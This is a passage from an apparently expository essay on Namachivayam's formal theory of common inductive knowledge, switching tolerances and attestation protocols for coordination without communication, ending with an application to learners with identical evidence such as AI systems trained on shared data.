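| First | 0, 1, 2 | Bob cannot tell 3 from 4 |
| Second | 0, 1 | Alice cannot tell 2 from 3 |
| Third | 0, 1 | No removal |

C(P) is therefore "at most one leak". With two leaks, both can inductively know P, but Alice cannot know that Bob can, because she cannot rule out a third leak. The empty set is also a fixed point, because nobody can know something that is false in every world, so C(P) is defined as the largest fixed point. One always exists by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which applies because weakening a proposition never makes it harder to know.

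With infinitely many worlds, the removals may not finish in finitely many rounds. Namachivayam's slides show how the list continues for deductive learners. The first statement after all the finite levels is that everyone can verify every one of them, the next is that everyone can verify that statement, and so on.

In the example of the leaks, "at most one leak" is also a single witness that works for both Alice and Bob. Whenever a true witness generates common inductive knowledge of P in Lewis's way, P is also common inductive knowledge on Namachivayam's definition. Whether the converse holds depends on the learners' tolerances, although C(P) is the same for all tolerances of at least one.

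### A proof system that may be incomplete

Namachivayam also provides a formal language for these notions, with axioms and rules for proving statements in it. One axiom is that a learner has some true reason to believe P exactly when she has some true reason to believe that she has one. The system is sound, meaning everything provable in it is true in every world of every model. Namachivayam conjectures that it is also complete, meaning the converse holds, but grants that completeness may require further axioms or rules.

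The main obstacle to proving completeness is the operator for inductive reason, R. Logicians usually prove completeness by constructing a model in which an operator applies to a statement at one world if the statement is true at all the worlds related to that world. This works only for "normal" operators, which obey the distribution axiom. For R, the axiom would be that anyone with inductive reason to believe both "if A then B" and A has inductive reason to believe B. Bob is a counterexample, because he has inductive reason to believe W and "if W then P", which is a logical truth, but never has inductive reason to believe P. Namachivayam suggests first looking for a completeness proof for a part of the language that contains only normal operators.

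A related theory already has such proofs. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González, in *Topological Evidence Logics*, also use a separate topology for each agent's evidence, but their operators for knowledge and belief are normal. To know P, an agent needs true evidence that entails P and is consistent with any other evidence she could have in the worlds she considers possible. In one example, Alice and Bob both have fallible evidence for the same true proposition. Alice knows it, but Bob does not, because he cannot rule out a world in which he would have evidence against it.

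However, their logic does not suit the example of the laboratories with the particle detector. No number of days without a decay entails that a decay will never happen, so on this definition nobody could ever know, or even believe, that it never will. The completeness result of Baltag and colleagues also concerns a form of distributed knowledge, which is what agents know between them, rather than common knowledge.

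### How much of Lewis's notion survives

Namachivayam aims to keep the spirit of Lewis's account with as few extra assumptions as possible, and does not claim to settle what Lewis meant. One large difference is where induction comes in. For Ann and Ben, the uncertain step is from their conversation to her return, but Namachivayam requires the step from W to P to be deductive. The conversation does not entail that Ann will return, so in this theory it does not indicate that she will. We would need a stronger witness, such as "Ann said that she would come back, and she will keep her word". Ann and Ben may both have inductive reason to believe this, but it is not a public event they could simply observe.

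The theory also only partly restores Lewis's "thereby", the requirement that a reason to believe W contribute to the reason to believe P. It improves on the simple "if she has reason to believe W, she has reason to believe P", because already having a reason to believe P is no longer enough for W to indicate P. But if Paris is in France in every possible world of the model, the conversation still indicates this to Ann and Ben. W also indicates P if the evidence entails P without W. The composite reasons in Vromen's logic are closer to Lewis here, since the reason to believe P always includes the reason to believe W.

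Contradictory reasons are less of a problem. Suppose a learner who accepts one switch is about to see a sequence of digits, each 0 or 1. She can decide "the third digit is 1" with one switch whether she starts with Yes or No, so she has inductive reason to believe both this proposition and its negation. But she has no inductive reason to believe their conjunction, because she can decide a contradiction without any switches by always saying No. Vromen's logic does let her combine the two beliefs.

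Still, these are strange reasons. Nixon's religion and his party support opposite conclusions about whether he was a pacifist, but the learner has seen no evidence about the third digit. Her "reason to believe" is closer to permission to start with Yes than to what Lewis meant by the phrase.

Lewis also allowed common knowledge of something false. For example, people could have common knowledge that Ann will return even if she changes her mind overnight. In Namachivayam's theory, a false witness can still generate the whole hierarchy of deductive reasons, but C(P) always entails P. That entailment suits anyone who wants common knowledge to be knowledge, but it leaves out the case where people share good reasons and are all wrong.

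The most important simplification is of inductive standards. Lewis's term covered everything that affects how a person generalises, including which patterns she notices. Namachivayam's learners all follow the same norm, to decide questions with as few switches as possible, and differ only in how many switches they will accept. This puts their standards on a scale, which Cubitt and Sugden's lists of inference rules did not provide. But two newcomers to Oberlin who draw different rules from the same phone calls would count as having the same standards if they accept the same number of switches.

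## What differences in switching tolerance change, and what they leave alone

If Alice accepts one change of mind and Bob accepts a thousand, P becomes common inductive knowledge between them in the same worlds as it would if both accepted a thousand. Namachivayam proved that C(P) is the same set of worlds whatever the learners' tolerances are, provided each is at least 1. This holds for every proposition, every finite group of learners and every choice of information bases.

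But whether a particular witness W generates common inductive knowledge of P can depend on a single switch.

### Why the number of switches drops out

The definition of C(P) uses only P and the operators Sᵢ, where Sᵢ(P) is the set of worlds in which learner i can inductively know P. So it is enough to show that Sᵢ(P) does not depend on the learner's tolerance, n.

The proof starts by showing that Sᵢ(P) is the union of all the (n+1)-open sets that entail P. Suppose first that the learner can inductively know P in some world. Then some W true in that world and some evidence E together entail P, and from E onwards she can decide W by starting with Yes and switching at most n times. So W ∩ E is E minus an n-open set, which makes it (n+1)-open. It also contains that world and entails P.

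Suppose instead that the actual world belongs to an (n+1)-open set W that entails P. W automatically indicates P to the learner, so she only needs evidence that gives her inductive reason to believe W. Some method decides W with at most n switches after its first Yes, and it eventually outputs Yes because W is true. From then on, she could start with Yes and need at most n switches. Among all the evidence she receives in this world, pick a piece after which she needs the fewest switches if she starts with Yes, and call that number k. At that point she has inductive reason to believe W unless she would need fewer than k switches by starting with No. But then she would still have to switch to Yes later, and from there she would need even fewer switches, which contradicts the choice of k.

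The next step removes n. A world belongs to a nested difference when it belongs to an odd number of the sets, so it is in the first but not the second, or in the third but not the fourth, and so on:

U₁ − (U₂ − (U₃ − (U₄ − …))) = (U₁ − U₂) ∪ (U₃ − U₄) ∪ …

Each piece on the right is 2-open. For example, "none or exactly two 1s" needs three switches, but it is the union of "no 1s" and "exactly two 1s", which need only one each. So any world in an (n+1)-open subset of P is also in a 2-open subset of P. Conversely, if n is at least 1, every 2-open set is also (n+1)-open, because a learner does not have to use all the switches she accepts. Therefore, for every tolerance of at least 1:

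Sᵢ(P) = the union of all the 2-open sets that entail P.

Since n no longer appears, C(P) cannot depend on it either.

The rest of the proof describes C(P) itself. If two sets are 2-open, so is their overlap:

(U₁ − U₂) ∩ (V₁ − V₂) = (U₁ ∩ V₁) − (U₂ ∪ V₂)

Each piece of evidence is 2-open, so every world belongs to at least one 2-open set. The 2-open sets therefore meet the same two conditions as an information basis, and they generate their own topology. It is called the Skula topology and is covered in *Non-Hausdorff Separation Axioms* (Zhou, 2025). Its open sets are the unions of 2-open sets, and Sᵢ(P) is the interior of P, the largest open set inside P. The interior of P in the learner's original topology is the set of worlds where she can verify P, while the interior in the Skula topology is the set of worlds where she can inductively know P.

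With several learners, C(P) is the largest set X that equals P ∩ S₁(X) ∩ S₂(X) ∩ …. The sets that satisfy this equation are exactly the subsets of P that are open in every learner's new topology. The union of all such subsets is also one of them, so it is the largest. C(P) is therefore the interior of P in the intersection of the learners' new topologies.

### A witness that needs a second switch

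Namachivayam uses an example with three worlds to show that witnesses behave differently. We can picture it as a network of pipes with no leaks (w₁), one leak (w₂) or two leaks (w₃). Alice has one lamp that lights if there is at least one leak and another that lights if there are two. Bob has a single lamp, which lights only if there is exactly one. As before, a lamp may take any length of time to light. The possible evidence is:

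- Alice: {w₁, w₂, w₃}, {w₂, w₃} and {w₃}
- Bob: {w₁, w₂, w₃} and {w₂}

Let P be "the number of leaks is even", which is {w₁, w₃}, and let the witness W be the same set. W entails P, so it indicates P to both learners in every world. The only open question at the first level is in which worlds each learner has inductive reason to believe W.

Bob can say Yes from the start and switch to No if his lamp lights. That takes one switch, so as long as he accepts one switch, he has inductive reason to believe W in every world.

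To decide W from the start, Alice has to say Yes, switch to No when the first lamp lights, and switch back to Yes if the second one does. If she accepts only one switch, her initial evidence gives her no inductive reason to believe W. Neither does {w₂, w₃}, because from there she does best to say No unless the second lamp lights. Only {w₃} gives her reason to believe W, because it entails W. She therefore has W as deductive reason to believe P only in w₃.

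The hierarchy then fails at the second level because of Bob. He has W as deductive reason to believe that they both have W as deductive reason to believe P only if W and his evidence entail that there are two leaks. But while his lamp is dark, W leaves open that there are no leaks. If the lamp lights, W is false and he has no inductive reason to believe it.

If Alice accepts two switches, her initial evidence is enough. Both then have W as deductive reason to believe P in every world. Everything entails a proposition that is true in every world, so all the higher levels hold too. Here are the results, with Bob's tolerance at 1 throughout:

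| Set of worlds | Alice's tolerance is 1 | Alice's tolerance is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rₐ(W), where Alice has inductive reason to believe W | {w₃} | all |
| Bₐ(W, P), where Alice has W as deductive reason to believe P | {w₃} | all |
| R_b(W) and B_b(W, P), the same for Bob | all | all |
| First level, for both | {w₃} | all |
| Second level, for both | none | all |
| G(W, P), where W generates common inductive knowledge of P | none | all |
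| Sₐ(P) and S_b(P), where each can inductively know P | {w₁, w₃} | {w₁, w₃} |
| C(P) | {w₁, w₃} | {w₁, w₃} |

No other witness would help Alice when her tolerance is 1. Bob receives the same evidence in w₁ and w₃, so {w₁, w₃} is the only set he can ever have as deductive reason to believe P. On Lewis's definition, which requires a single true witness for everyone, one extra switch for Alice therefore takes P from being common inductive knowledge nowhere to being so wherever it is true. (With a tolerance of 2, W generates the hierarchy even in w₂, but both W and P are false there.)

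C(P) stays the same because Alice can use different reasons in different worlds. For her, {w₁} is 2-open because it is the set of all worlds minus {w₂, w₃}, and {w₃} is 2-open because it is open. She can therefore inductively know P in w₁ by way of "no leaks" and in w₃ by way of "two leaks". Bob can know it in both worlds by way of {w₁, w₃}.

Namachivayam notes that similar examples exist at arbitrarily high tolerances. Suppose there can be up to 100 leaks. Alice has a lamp for "at least one", another for "at least two" and so on up to 100, and Bob's lamp lights if the number is odd. Alice needs 100 switches to decide whether the number is even. If she accepts only 99, "the number is even" cannot become common inductive knowledge in Lewis's sense anywhere. If she accepts 100, it can become so wherever it is true.

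Tolerating more switches can also stop a witness from generating common inductive knowledge of a proposition. Suppose Bob has the same two lamps as Alice in the three-world example, and let Q be "there are two leaks". If both accept one switch, W generates common inductive knowledge of Q in w₃, because neither has inductive reason to believe W until the second lamp lights. If both accept two switches, they have inductive reason to believe W from the start, when there may still be no leaks, so W no longer indicates Q to either of them. Q can still become common inductive knowledge, but only through a different witness, such as Q itself.

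### Learners who accept no switches

The theorem does not cover deductive learners, whose tolerance is 0. For them, (n+1)-open means 1-open, so Sᵢ(P) is the union of the open sets that entail P. This union is the set of worlds where the evidence will eventually entail P.

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same endless sequence of digits, and let P be "no 1s ever". P is 2-open for both of them, so if both accept at least one switch, C(P) is P. But if Bob is a deductive learner, he can never know P, because no evidence ever entails it. Baltag and colleagues remark that the problem of induction seems formidable for a learner held to absolute certainty. Since C(P) contains only worlds where everyone can know P, Bob's standard alone makes it empty and prevents common knowledge of P for the whole group.

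Alice's tolerance makes no difference here. If she accepted a thousand switches instead of one, C(P) would still be empty, whereas if Bob accepted one instead of none, C(P) would be P. The proof gives a slightly more general result than the theorem, which is that C(P) in a mixed group depends on which learners have a tolerance of 0 but not on the tolerances of the others.

With the three possible numbers of leaks, C(P) is also empty if either person is a deductive learner. If Alice is the deductive learner, she can know that the number is even only when there are two leaks, and Bob cannot distinguish that case from no leaks. If Bob is a deductive learner, he can never know that the number is even, because his lamp can only show that it is odd.

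Deductive learners don't prevent common knowledge of a proposition that the evidence will verify if it is true. For example, "at least one 1" is open for everyone who watches the digits, so it can become common knowledge wherever it is true, whatever their switching tolerances.

The first switch matters much more than the rest because it lets a learner affirm something that later evidence might refute, so she can know P in worlds where she could not before. Further switches let her combine several such propositions into one, as Alice does with "no leaks" and "two leaks", but they do not add any worlds where she can know P.

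### Is the invariance a merit?

Namachivayam calls the invariance "a feature and not a bug", arguing that a definition of this kind should be robust to changes in people's standards. One argument for this is that people seldom know each other's standards exactly. If C(P) depended on Alice's exact tolerance, Bob would have to know that tolerance. He only needs to know that it isn't 0, since she can inductively know P in the same worlds whether she accepts one switch or fifty. Namachivayam's models fix each tolerance in advance and so cannot represent Bob's uncertainty, but this part of the proof would still hold if they did.

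The invariance depends on letting people have different reasons, and it fails if they must share a witness, as the leaks example shows. Namachivayam replies to this objection that Lewis's hierarchy never required a shared reason. Bob can know that Alice has a reason to believe that the number is even without knowing whether that reason is "no leaks" or "two leaks". This is a fair reading of the hierarchy, but it gives up something Lewis wanted from a basis, a single event that both people can reason from. Ann and Ben's conversation was such an event, whereas Bob could never use either of Alice's reasons himself.

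A further difficulty concerns Alice alone. Her reason depends on which world she is in, and she does not know which one that is. But she can pursue both inquiries at once:

| Alice's evidence | Are there no leaks? | Are there two leaks? | Is the number even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp lit | Yes | No | Yes |
| First lamp lit | No | No | No |
| Both lamps lit | No | Yes | Yes |

She switches only once in each inquiry, but she changes her mind twice about whether the number is even. So a tolerance of 1 limits her switches within each inquiry but not how often she changes her mind about P. With up to 100 leaks, she could take up "exactly two", "exactly four" and so on in turn as the lamps light, and change her mind about P a hundred times without exceeding her limit on any question.

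Whether the invariance is reasonable therefore depends on what the limit is for. If it describes how much revision a learner accepts within any one inquiry, C(P) satisfies it. But the scientists in separate laboratories can retract the hypothesis itself only a limited number of times, and they cannot avoid this limit by dividing the hypothesis into narrower ones.

In earlier slides, Namachivayam said that people can coordinate in more worlds as they become willing to retract more often. Namachivayam claimed that some joint plan succeeds in each world of C(P), though there may be no single plan that succeeds in all of them. But in the example with 100 leaks, no joint plan succeeds in any world of C(P) if Alice's tolerance is too low, because Bob cannot distinguish one even number from another and Alice cannot decide whether the number is even. The theorem's description of C(P) also changed,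 from the worlds where P "is common inductive knowledge" in the abstract of February 2026 to the worlds where P "can become" so in a later version. The later wording is more accurate, because the definition of C(P) does not guarantee that the learners pursue the inquiries that would give them this knowledge.

Saying that a learner "can" know something claims little here, especially if her evidence is very detailed. Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of digits. For any particular sequence, "the digits will be exactly these" needs only one switch, because the first different digit refutes it. So every set that contains a single world is 2-open, and Sᵢ(P) is P for every proposition. (*Locally closed sets and submaximal spaces* (2022) states the general fact that the 2-open sets generate a topology in which every set is open, if every point is closed in the original one.) She can therefore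 inductively know "infinitely many 1s" wherever it is true, although no method can decide it. To know it, she would have to affirm some true proposition that entails it and that she can decide, such as "every second digit is a 1". But any method she follows can propose only countably many of these, and they never cover all the worlds with infinitely many 1s. A higher tolerance adds nothing to what she can know, because with a tolerance of 1 she can already know anything true.

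When there are only finitely many worlds, C(P) is a familiar notion. In each world, the learner's evidence eventually stops getting stronger. Two worlds are in the same cell if they lead to the same final evidence, and Zhou calls such worlds topologically indistinguishable. In the three-world example, Bob's cells are {w₁, w₃} and {w₂}. Each cell is 2-open because it is the final evidence minus the worlds where stronger evidence would arrive. Every 2-open set is also a union of cells. So a learner with a tolerance of at least 1 can inductively know P exactly when P is true throughout her cell.

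This is Aumann's definition of knowledge, so C(P) is the set of worlds where P is common knowledge in his sense for people who have all the evidence they will ever get and know that they have it. Namachivayam's learners often cannot tell whether their evidence is complete, and then they need induction to proceed as if it were. The theory was meant to restore the inductive standards that Aumann's definition leaves out, but in the finite case the only difference in standards that affects C(P) is whether learners accept no switches or at least one. Their exact tolerances beyond that affect only which witnesses work.

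The robustness claim also covers only one kind of difference between standards. Namachivayam's learners all follow the same norm of efficiency, so their standards differ only in one number, their switching tolerance. They are also all willing to inquire into any proposition they can decide within that tolerance. The proof relies on this willingness when it replaces a complex proposition with simpler ones, because it assumes that the learner would inquire into each simpler one separately.

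Suppose that Alice, in the three-world example, would ask whether the number of leaks is even or whether there are two, but never thinks to ask whether there are none. If she accepts one switch, she can know that the number is even only when there are two leaks. Bob cannot know that there are two, so C(P), computed with the questions she would ask, is empty. If she accepts two switches, she can decide directly whether the number is even, and C(P) is {w₁, w₃} again. The tolerance now matters even though it is at least 1 in both cases, so the invariance depends on learners being open to the simpler hypotheses as well as willing to change their minds.

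## Agreement without communication: the inductive coordinated attack

Besides the possibility of common inductive knowledge, the scientists in the separate laboratories need a plan, agreed before the experiments begin, for what each of them will report for every possible result. Namachivayam proved exactly when a safe plan of this kind exists and in which worlds it can succeed.

### Three requirements

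An attestation strategy for learner i assigns an answer, Yes or "?", to every piece of evidence she might have. Yes affirms P, and "?" defers judgement. After her first Yes, her answer may change at most nᵢ times, where nᵢ is her switching tolerance, so in every world she eventually settles on one answer. An attestation protocol consists of one strategy for each learner. It solves the problem for P if it meets three requirements:

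- Validity: nobody settles on Yes in a world where P is false.
- Agreement: in every world, either everyone settles on Yes or everyone settles on deferring.
- Nontriviality: there is at least one world where everyone settles on Yes.

The protocol's success set is the set of worlds where everyone settles on Yes. In the laboratory case, P is the hypothesis, and if the protocol satisfies both validity and agreement, no scientist is penalized for affirming it wrongly or alone.

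The limit nᵢ applies to changes in both directions. A laboratory that affirms the hypothesis in March, withdraws its affirmation in May and affirms the hypothesis again in June has switched twice but retracted only once.

The classical problem has similar requirements. In the version that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, exchanges messages over unreliable links, and must make a final choice after a fixed number of rounds. If any computer starts with 0, they must all choose 0. If they all start with 1 and every message arrives, they must all choose 1. This last condition corresponds to nontriviality, because without it the computers could always choose 0.

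No deterministic algorithm can meet these requirements. Varghese and Lynch found a randomised one that keeps the chance of disagreement over R rounds to 1/R, or 1 per cent for 100 rounds, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that this is the best possible. This version of the problem has a deadline and allows a small chance of disagreement. In Namachivayam's version, the learners exchange no messages and have no deadline, but any disagreement must eventually end.

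### When a plan exists

Namachivayam's main theorem on the problem is that a protocol with success set W exists if and only if W is a non-empty subset of P that is (nᵢ + 1)-open for every learner i.

The proof uses the earlier result that a learner can settle on Yes in exactly the worlds in W, with at most n switches after her first Yes, if and only if W is (n + 1)-open for her. That result was about methods that answer Yes or No, but it applies here if we read "?" as No.

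Suppose some protocol solves the problem with success set W. The agreement condition implies that every learner settles on Yes in exactly the worlds in W, so W is (nᵢ + 1)-open for each learner i. Validity implies that W is a subset of P, and nontriviality implies that W is not empty.

Now suppose instead that a set W meets the conditions. Each learner writes W as a nested difference of nᵢ + 1 sets that are open for her, says Yes whenever her evidence entails an odd number of them, and otherwise defers. As before, each learner settles on Yes in exactly the worlds in W, which gives agreement. Validity follows because W is a subset of P.

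Each learner carries out this construction separately, with her own instruments and her own tolerance. Only W has to be the same for everyone.

In the network with up to four leaks, Alice has lamps for at least one, two and four leaks, Bob has lamps for at least two and three, and both accept one switch. P is "at most three leaks". Let W be "at most one leak", which is 2-open for both because each can verify that there are at least two. They plan to say Yes from the start and to defer for good once the lamp for two leaks lights up.

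If there are two or three leaks, they both defer under this plan even though P is true. But no plan can do better, because Alice cannot distinguish two leaks from three, and Bob cannot distinguish three from four.

A plan is possible here because the lamps respond to the same leaks. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each watch a sequence of digits, and that any sequence of hers can occur with any sequence of his. Each person's final answer depends only on their own sequence. If the answers always match, neither can depend on the digits, so both settle on Yes in every world or in none. They could safely affirm only propositions that are true in every world. Laboratories that cannot communicate therefore need experiments that bear on some of the same facts.

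### Plans and witnesses

Every success set is also a witness in Lewis's sense. Recall that G(W, P) is the set of worlds where W generates common inductive knowledge of P. Suppose W is a success set for P. In every world in W, each learner at some point has inductive reason to believe W, because W is (nᵢ + 1)-open for her. W also indicates both P and itself to her, since it entails both. So wherever W is true, everyone has W as deductive reason to believe P and as deductive reason to believe W. By the induction rule for the hierarchy, all the higher levels follow, and therefore:

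W = W ∩ G(W, P)

Conversely, if this equation holds, then wherever W is true, P is true and everyone has inductive reason to believe W. So W is a subset of P that is (nᵢ + 1)-open for everyone. The success sets are therefore exactly the non-empty fixed points of the map that takes X to X ∩ G(X, P).

Namachivayam also proved that applying this map once to any set produces a fixed point. So if a witness works in only some of the worlds where it is true, we can restrict it to those worlds and get a plan. For example, when Alice and Bob had the same two lamps and accepted one switch each, "the number of leaks is even" generated common inductive knowledge of "there are two leaks" only when there were two. Restricting the witness leaves "there are two leaks", and the plan is to say Yes once the second lamp lights up.

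L(P) is the set of worlds where P can become common inductive knowledge in Lewis's sense, where a single true witness generates it for everyone. Since we can turn any such witness into a plan, L(P) is also the set of worlds where some protocol for P succeeds.

Different worlds in L(P) may require different protocols. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same endless sequence of digits, each accepts one switch, and P is "none or exactly two 1s". They can say Yes until the first 1, which succeeds if there are none. Or they can defer until the second 1 and then say Yes until a third, which succeeds if there are exactly two. L(P) therefore contains every world where P is true, but a plan that succeeded in all of them would need three switches. Alice and Bob must therefore choose one of the narrower plans before they see any digits.

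### How much of C(P) a plan can reach

No protocol for P can succeed outside C(P), the set of worlds where P can become common inductive knowledge by Namachivayam's definition. This is because a success set is a subset of P that everyone can inductively know wherever it is true, and C(P) is the largest such set. So L(P) lies within C(P), but it can be smaller. In the three-world example, a single missing switch for Alice leaves L(P) empty, while C(P) contains every world with an even number of leaks.

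If there are finitely many worlds, the learners' tolerances are high enough, and C(P) is not empty, then a single protocol can succeed throughout C(P). Namachivayam proves this by constructing the protocol. For each learner, C(P) is the union of finitely many 2-open sets W₀, W₁, …, Wₜ. Each Wₖ is a difference Oₖ − Oₖ′ of two sets that are open for her. She says Yes whenever, for some k, her evidence entails Oₖ and does not rule out Wₖ. Otherwise she defers.

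If the actual world is in Wₖ, her evidence eventually entails Oₖ and never rules out Wₖ, so she settles on Yes. If the actual world is outside C(P), then for each k either Oₖ is false or Oₖ′ is true. If Oₖ is false, her evidence never entails Oₖ. If Oₖ′ is true, her evidence eventually entails Oₖ′, which rules out Wₖ. Since there are only finitely many sets, she eventually defers for good.

She withdraws a Yes only after her evidence has ruled out the set Wₖ that supported it. Because evidence accumulates, that set can never support a Yes again, and each new Yes needs a different one of the t + 1 sets. She can therefore withdraw a Yes at most t + 1 times and return to Yes at most t times, so she switches at most 2t + 1 times after her first Yes.

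Alice may need fewer switches than the bound. With up to 100 leaks and a lamp for each number, there are 51 even numbers, so t is 50 and the bound is 101. But Alice needs only 100 switches to follow whether the number is even, because she never has to withdraw the Yes she gives when all her lamps are lit.

C(P) is thus an upper limit on what a plan can achieve. It is the same for all tolerances of at least 1, but the tolerances determine how close the learners can get to it. With infinitely many worlds, L(P) can be empty even when C(P) is not. Suppose there can be any finite number of leaks and Alice has a lamp for every number, while Bob's only lamp still lights up if the number is odd. Let P be "the number is even". C(P) is all of P, because each exact number is 2-open for Alice. Bob cannot distinguish one even number from another, so a plan would have to succeed for all of them. But Alice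 cannot decide whether the number is even within any fixed number of switches, so L(P) is empty however high their finite tolerances are.

### The retraction game

Namachivayam's slides turn the problem into a game between Alice and Bob. There are countably many worlds, and both players start from the same prior, which gives every world a positive probability. Each player chooses a strategy. In each world, Alice's payoff is:

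- 1 if P is true and both players settle on Yes
- 0 if she settles on deferring
- minus infinity if she settles on Yes, and P is false or Bob settles on deferring.

Bob's payoffs follow the same rule. Only the final answers matter, so delays and permitted changes of mind do not reduce a player's payoff. The slides limit retractions rather than switches. A player with n retractions can switch up to 2n times after the first Yes, so success sets in this game are (2n + 1)-open.

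A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Namachivayam proved that the equilibria are exactly the pairs that satisfy validity and agreement. If a pair violates either requirement, then in some world a player settles on Yes and gets minus infinity. That world has positive probability, so the player's expected payoff is also minus infinity, and they would do better by always deferring.

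Now suppose the pair satisfies both requirements, with success set W. Each player's expected payoff is the probability of W. Bob settles on Yes in exactly the worlds in W. If Alice changes her strategy, she suffers an infinite loss unless she settles on Yes only in those worlds. So she cannot win in any world where she was not already winning.

The infinite penalty is essential. In the example with up to four leaks, suppose the penalty is only 10, the probability of three leaks is 10 per cent and that of four is 0.1 per cent. Alice could say Yes unless her lamp for four leaks lights up, while Bob always says Yes. If there are four leaks, Bob alone affirms a falsehood. This risk lowers his expected payoff by 0.01, but deferring whenever his second lamp lit up would lower it by 0.1, because he would also defer when there were three leaks. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this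 is an equilibrium even though it violates both validity and agreement.

Always deferring is also an equilibrium, and only nontriviality excludes it. There may also be several useful equilibria. For example, when Alice and Bob watch the same digits and P is "none or exactly two 1s", she might follow the plan for no 1s while he follows the plan for exactly two. Each would then suffer an infinite loss in some world. Namachivayam's theorem does not cover how the learners choose the same equilibrium, so they must communicate before the experiments begin or have some other reason to expect each other to follow the same plan.

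### Whether coordination requires common knowledge

*Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) describes the usual view that people cannot coordinate without common knowledge, however many levels of knowledge they attain. This is correct for actions that must be simultaneous. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves that agents who perform such actions must have common knowledge of whatever conditions the actions require. But the laboratories may settle on their answers at different times.

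Gonczarowski and Moses had already shown that the usual view fails when timing is flexible. In one of their games, Alice and Bob can attack successfully whenever conditions are good, even though Bob learns that conditions are good only after Alice's deadline for attacking.

They proved that in a family of such games with an infinite penalty for failure, the players can gain from an equilibrium exactly when they can have asynchronous common knowledge that conditions are good and that both will be able to act in time. If the penalty is finite, a similar result holds with a version of common p-belief.

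In the inductive problem, learners can coordinate even if they can never deduce P. If the network has no leaks, Alice and Bob both settle on Yes, but neither can ever rule out a fourth leak. In every possible world, their plan leads them to settle on the same answer, and on Yes only if P is true. If both know the plan, they therefore have common knowledge of this from the start.

According to Namachivayam's slides, the usual view is that successful coordination is possible in some equilibrium if and only if P can become common knowledge. In the inductive problem, this is true of L(P) but not always of C(P). Namachivayam's definition lets people have different reasons, but to follow a safe plan they need a shared witness, a set of worlds that each of them can decide within their own tolerance. Namachivayam's definition can therefore include worlds where they cannot coordinate.

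### Faulty learners and open problems

Computer scientists study a related problem called stabilizing consensus. In *MinMax Algorithms for Stabilizing Consensus* (2019), each agent starts with a value and keeps updating its output until all the agents stabilise on one of the starting values. The paper's listed applications include replicated databases and blockchains. Under the definition in *Topological Characterization of Stabilizing Consensus* (2024), agents may revise their outputs, as Namachivayam's learners may, but only finitely often. In *A Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Solving Stabilizing Agreement* (2024), an agent likewise counts as having decided on a value once it chooses that value forever. But these agents only have to agree on one of their starting values, whereas Namachivayam's learners have to be right about the world.

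Namachivayam hopes that attestation protocols will lead to practical consensus algorithms, and suggests one for groups in which some learners may be dishonest or faulty. Someone outside the group asks all the learners to follow a protocol for P and adopts the majority's answer. The learners don't exchange messages, so the faulty ones can't mislead the rest. If fewer than half are faulty, the vote settles on the answer that all the honest learners settle on, which is Yes only if P is true.

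The vote protects only the person who counts it, so in the original problem one faulty colleague who never affirms can still expose all the other scientists to the penalty. The vote can also change more often than any honest learner's answer. If two of the three honest learners say Yes while the third is still deferring, the two faulty ones can switch the result back and forth until the third decides.

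Another extension would give each learner a separate witness, as Gonczarowski and Moses do for deductive knowledge. The definition in Namachivayam's slides seems too permissive for this. In the three-world example, let Alice's witness be "no leaks" and Bob's "the number is even", with a tolerance of 1 for each. In every world, each learner's witness is then a deductive reason for them to believe that the number is even, so all the higher levels hold as well. But if there are two leaks, Bob will settle on Yes about his witness and Alice on No about hers. An inductive version probably needs something like Gonczarowski and Moses's co-occurrence condition, so that the witnesses are true in the same worlds.

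Namachivayam also leaves open what happens when learners accept any finite number of switches, with no limit fixed in advance, but expects most of the results to carry over. This standard would help Alice when the number of leaks has no upper limit. Only finitely many lamps light up in each world, so she could change her answer each time one lights up and still settle on the right answer.

Real experiments are noisy, so their results seldom entail anything. Namachivayam suggests handling such data by building on Genin and Kelly's topology of statistical hypotheses. Genin and Kelly's tests accept a small chance of error at every sample size, so two laboratories using them could report different verdicts however many samples they take. A plan for laboratories with noisy data might therefore have to limit the probability of disagreement, as Varghese and Lynch's algorithm does.

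## Applying the result to AI systems that learn from shared data

AI systems that learn from the same data are a simpler case than scientists in separate laboratories, because none of the systems has private evidence. The result for identical evidence follows from Namachivayam's theorems in a few steps, though Namachivayam does not treat this case separately and never discusses AI training. Applying this result to trained systems requires several further assumptions, some of which fail.

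### When everyone has the same evidence

If all the learners have the same information basis, the same propositions are 2-open for all of them. A learner with a tolerance of at least 1 can inductively know P in exactly the worlds that belong to some 2-open subset of P. So if every learner's tolerance is at least 1, they can all inductively know P in the same set of worlds, K.

C(P) equals K. Every world in C(P) is in K, because everyone can inductively know P there. Conversely, each world in K belongs to a 2-open subset of P that lies entirely within K, so wherever K is true, everyone can inductively know K as well as P. Every world in K is therefore in C(P).

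L(P), the set of worlds where some joint plan succeeds, is also K. Every non-empty 2-open subset of P is the success set of some plan, because everyone accepts the one switch it needs, and no plan succeeds outside C(P). So if every tolerance is at least 1:

S₁(P) = S₂(P) = … = C(P) = L(P)

Whatever one of these learners could come to know alone can therefore become common inductive knowledge among all of them, even on Lewis's stricter definition. Suppose two laboratories watch the same particle detector, and one accepts a single retraction while the other accepts a thousand. If it is true that no decay will ever happen, this can still become common inductive knowledge between them.

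Suppose one of the learners, Bob, is deductive. He can know P only in the worlds where the evidence eventually entails it. Everyone else can know P in those worlds too, and the plan of waiting until the evidence entails P succeeds in all of them. So C(P), L(P) and the set of worlds where everyone can inductively know P all shrink to the worlds where the learners can verify P. Alice may still be able to know P in other worlds, but she cannot share that knowledge with Bob.

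### Choosing the same plan

The least tolerant learner limits every joint plan. If m is the smallest tolerance in the group, the possible success sets are the non-empty (m + 1)-open subsets of P, because any set simple enough for the least tolerant learner is also simple enough for the others.

Suppose Alice accepts one switch, Bob accepts three, and both watch the same endless sequence of digits. Let P again be "none or exactly two 1s". "No 1s" and "exactly two 1s" each still have a one-switch plan, but a plan that covers both would take three switches, so Alice cannot follow it.

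Bob could decide P by himself. If he does so while Alice says Yes until the first 1 and then defers for good, then whenever there are exactly two 1s, Bob settles on Yes and Alice on deferring. This happens even though P is true, they have seen the same digits, and neither has made a mistake. To avoid it, Bob has to use fewer switches than he would accept and know which plan Alice is following.

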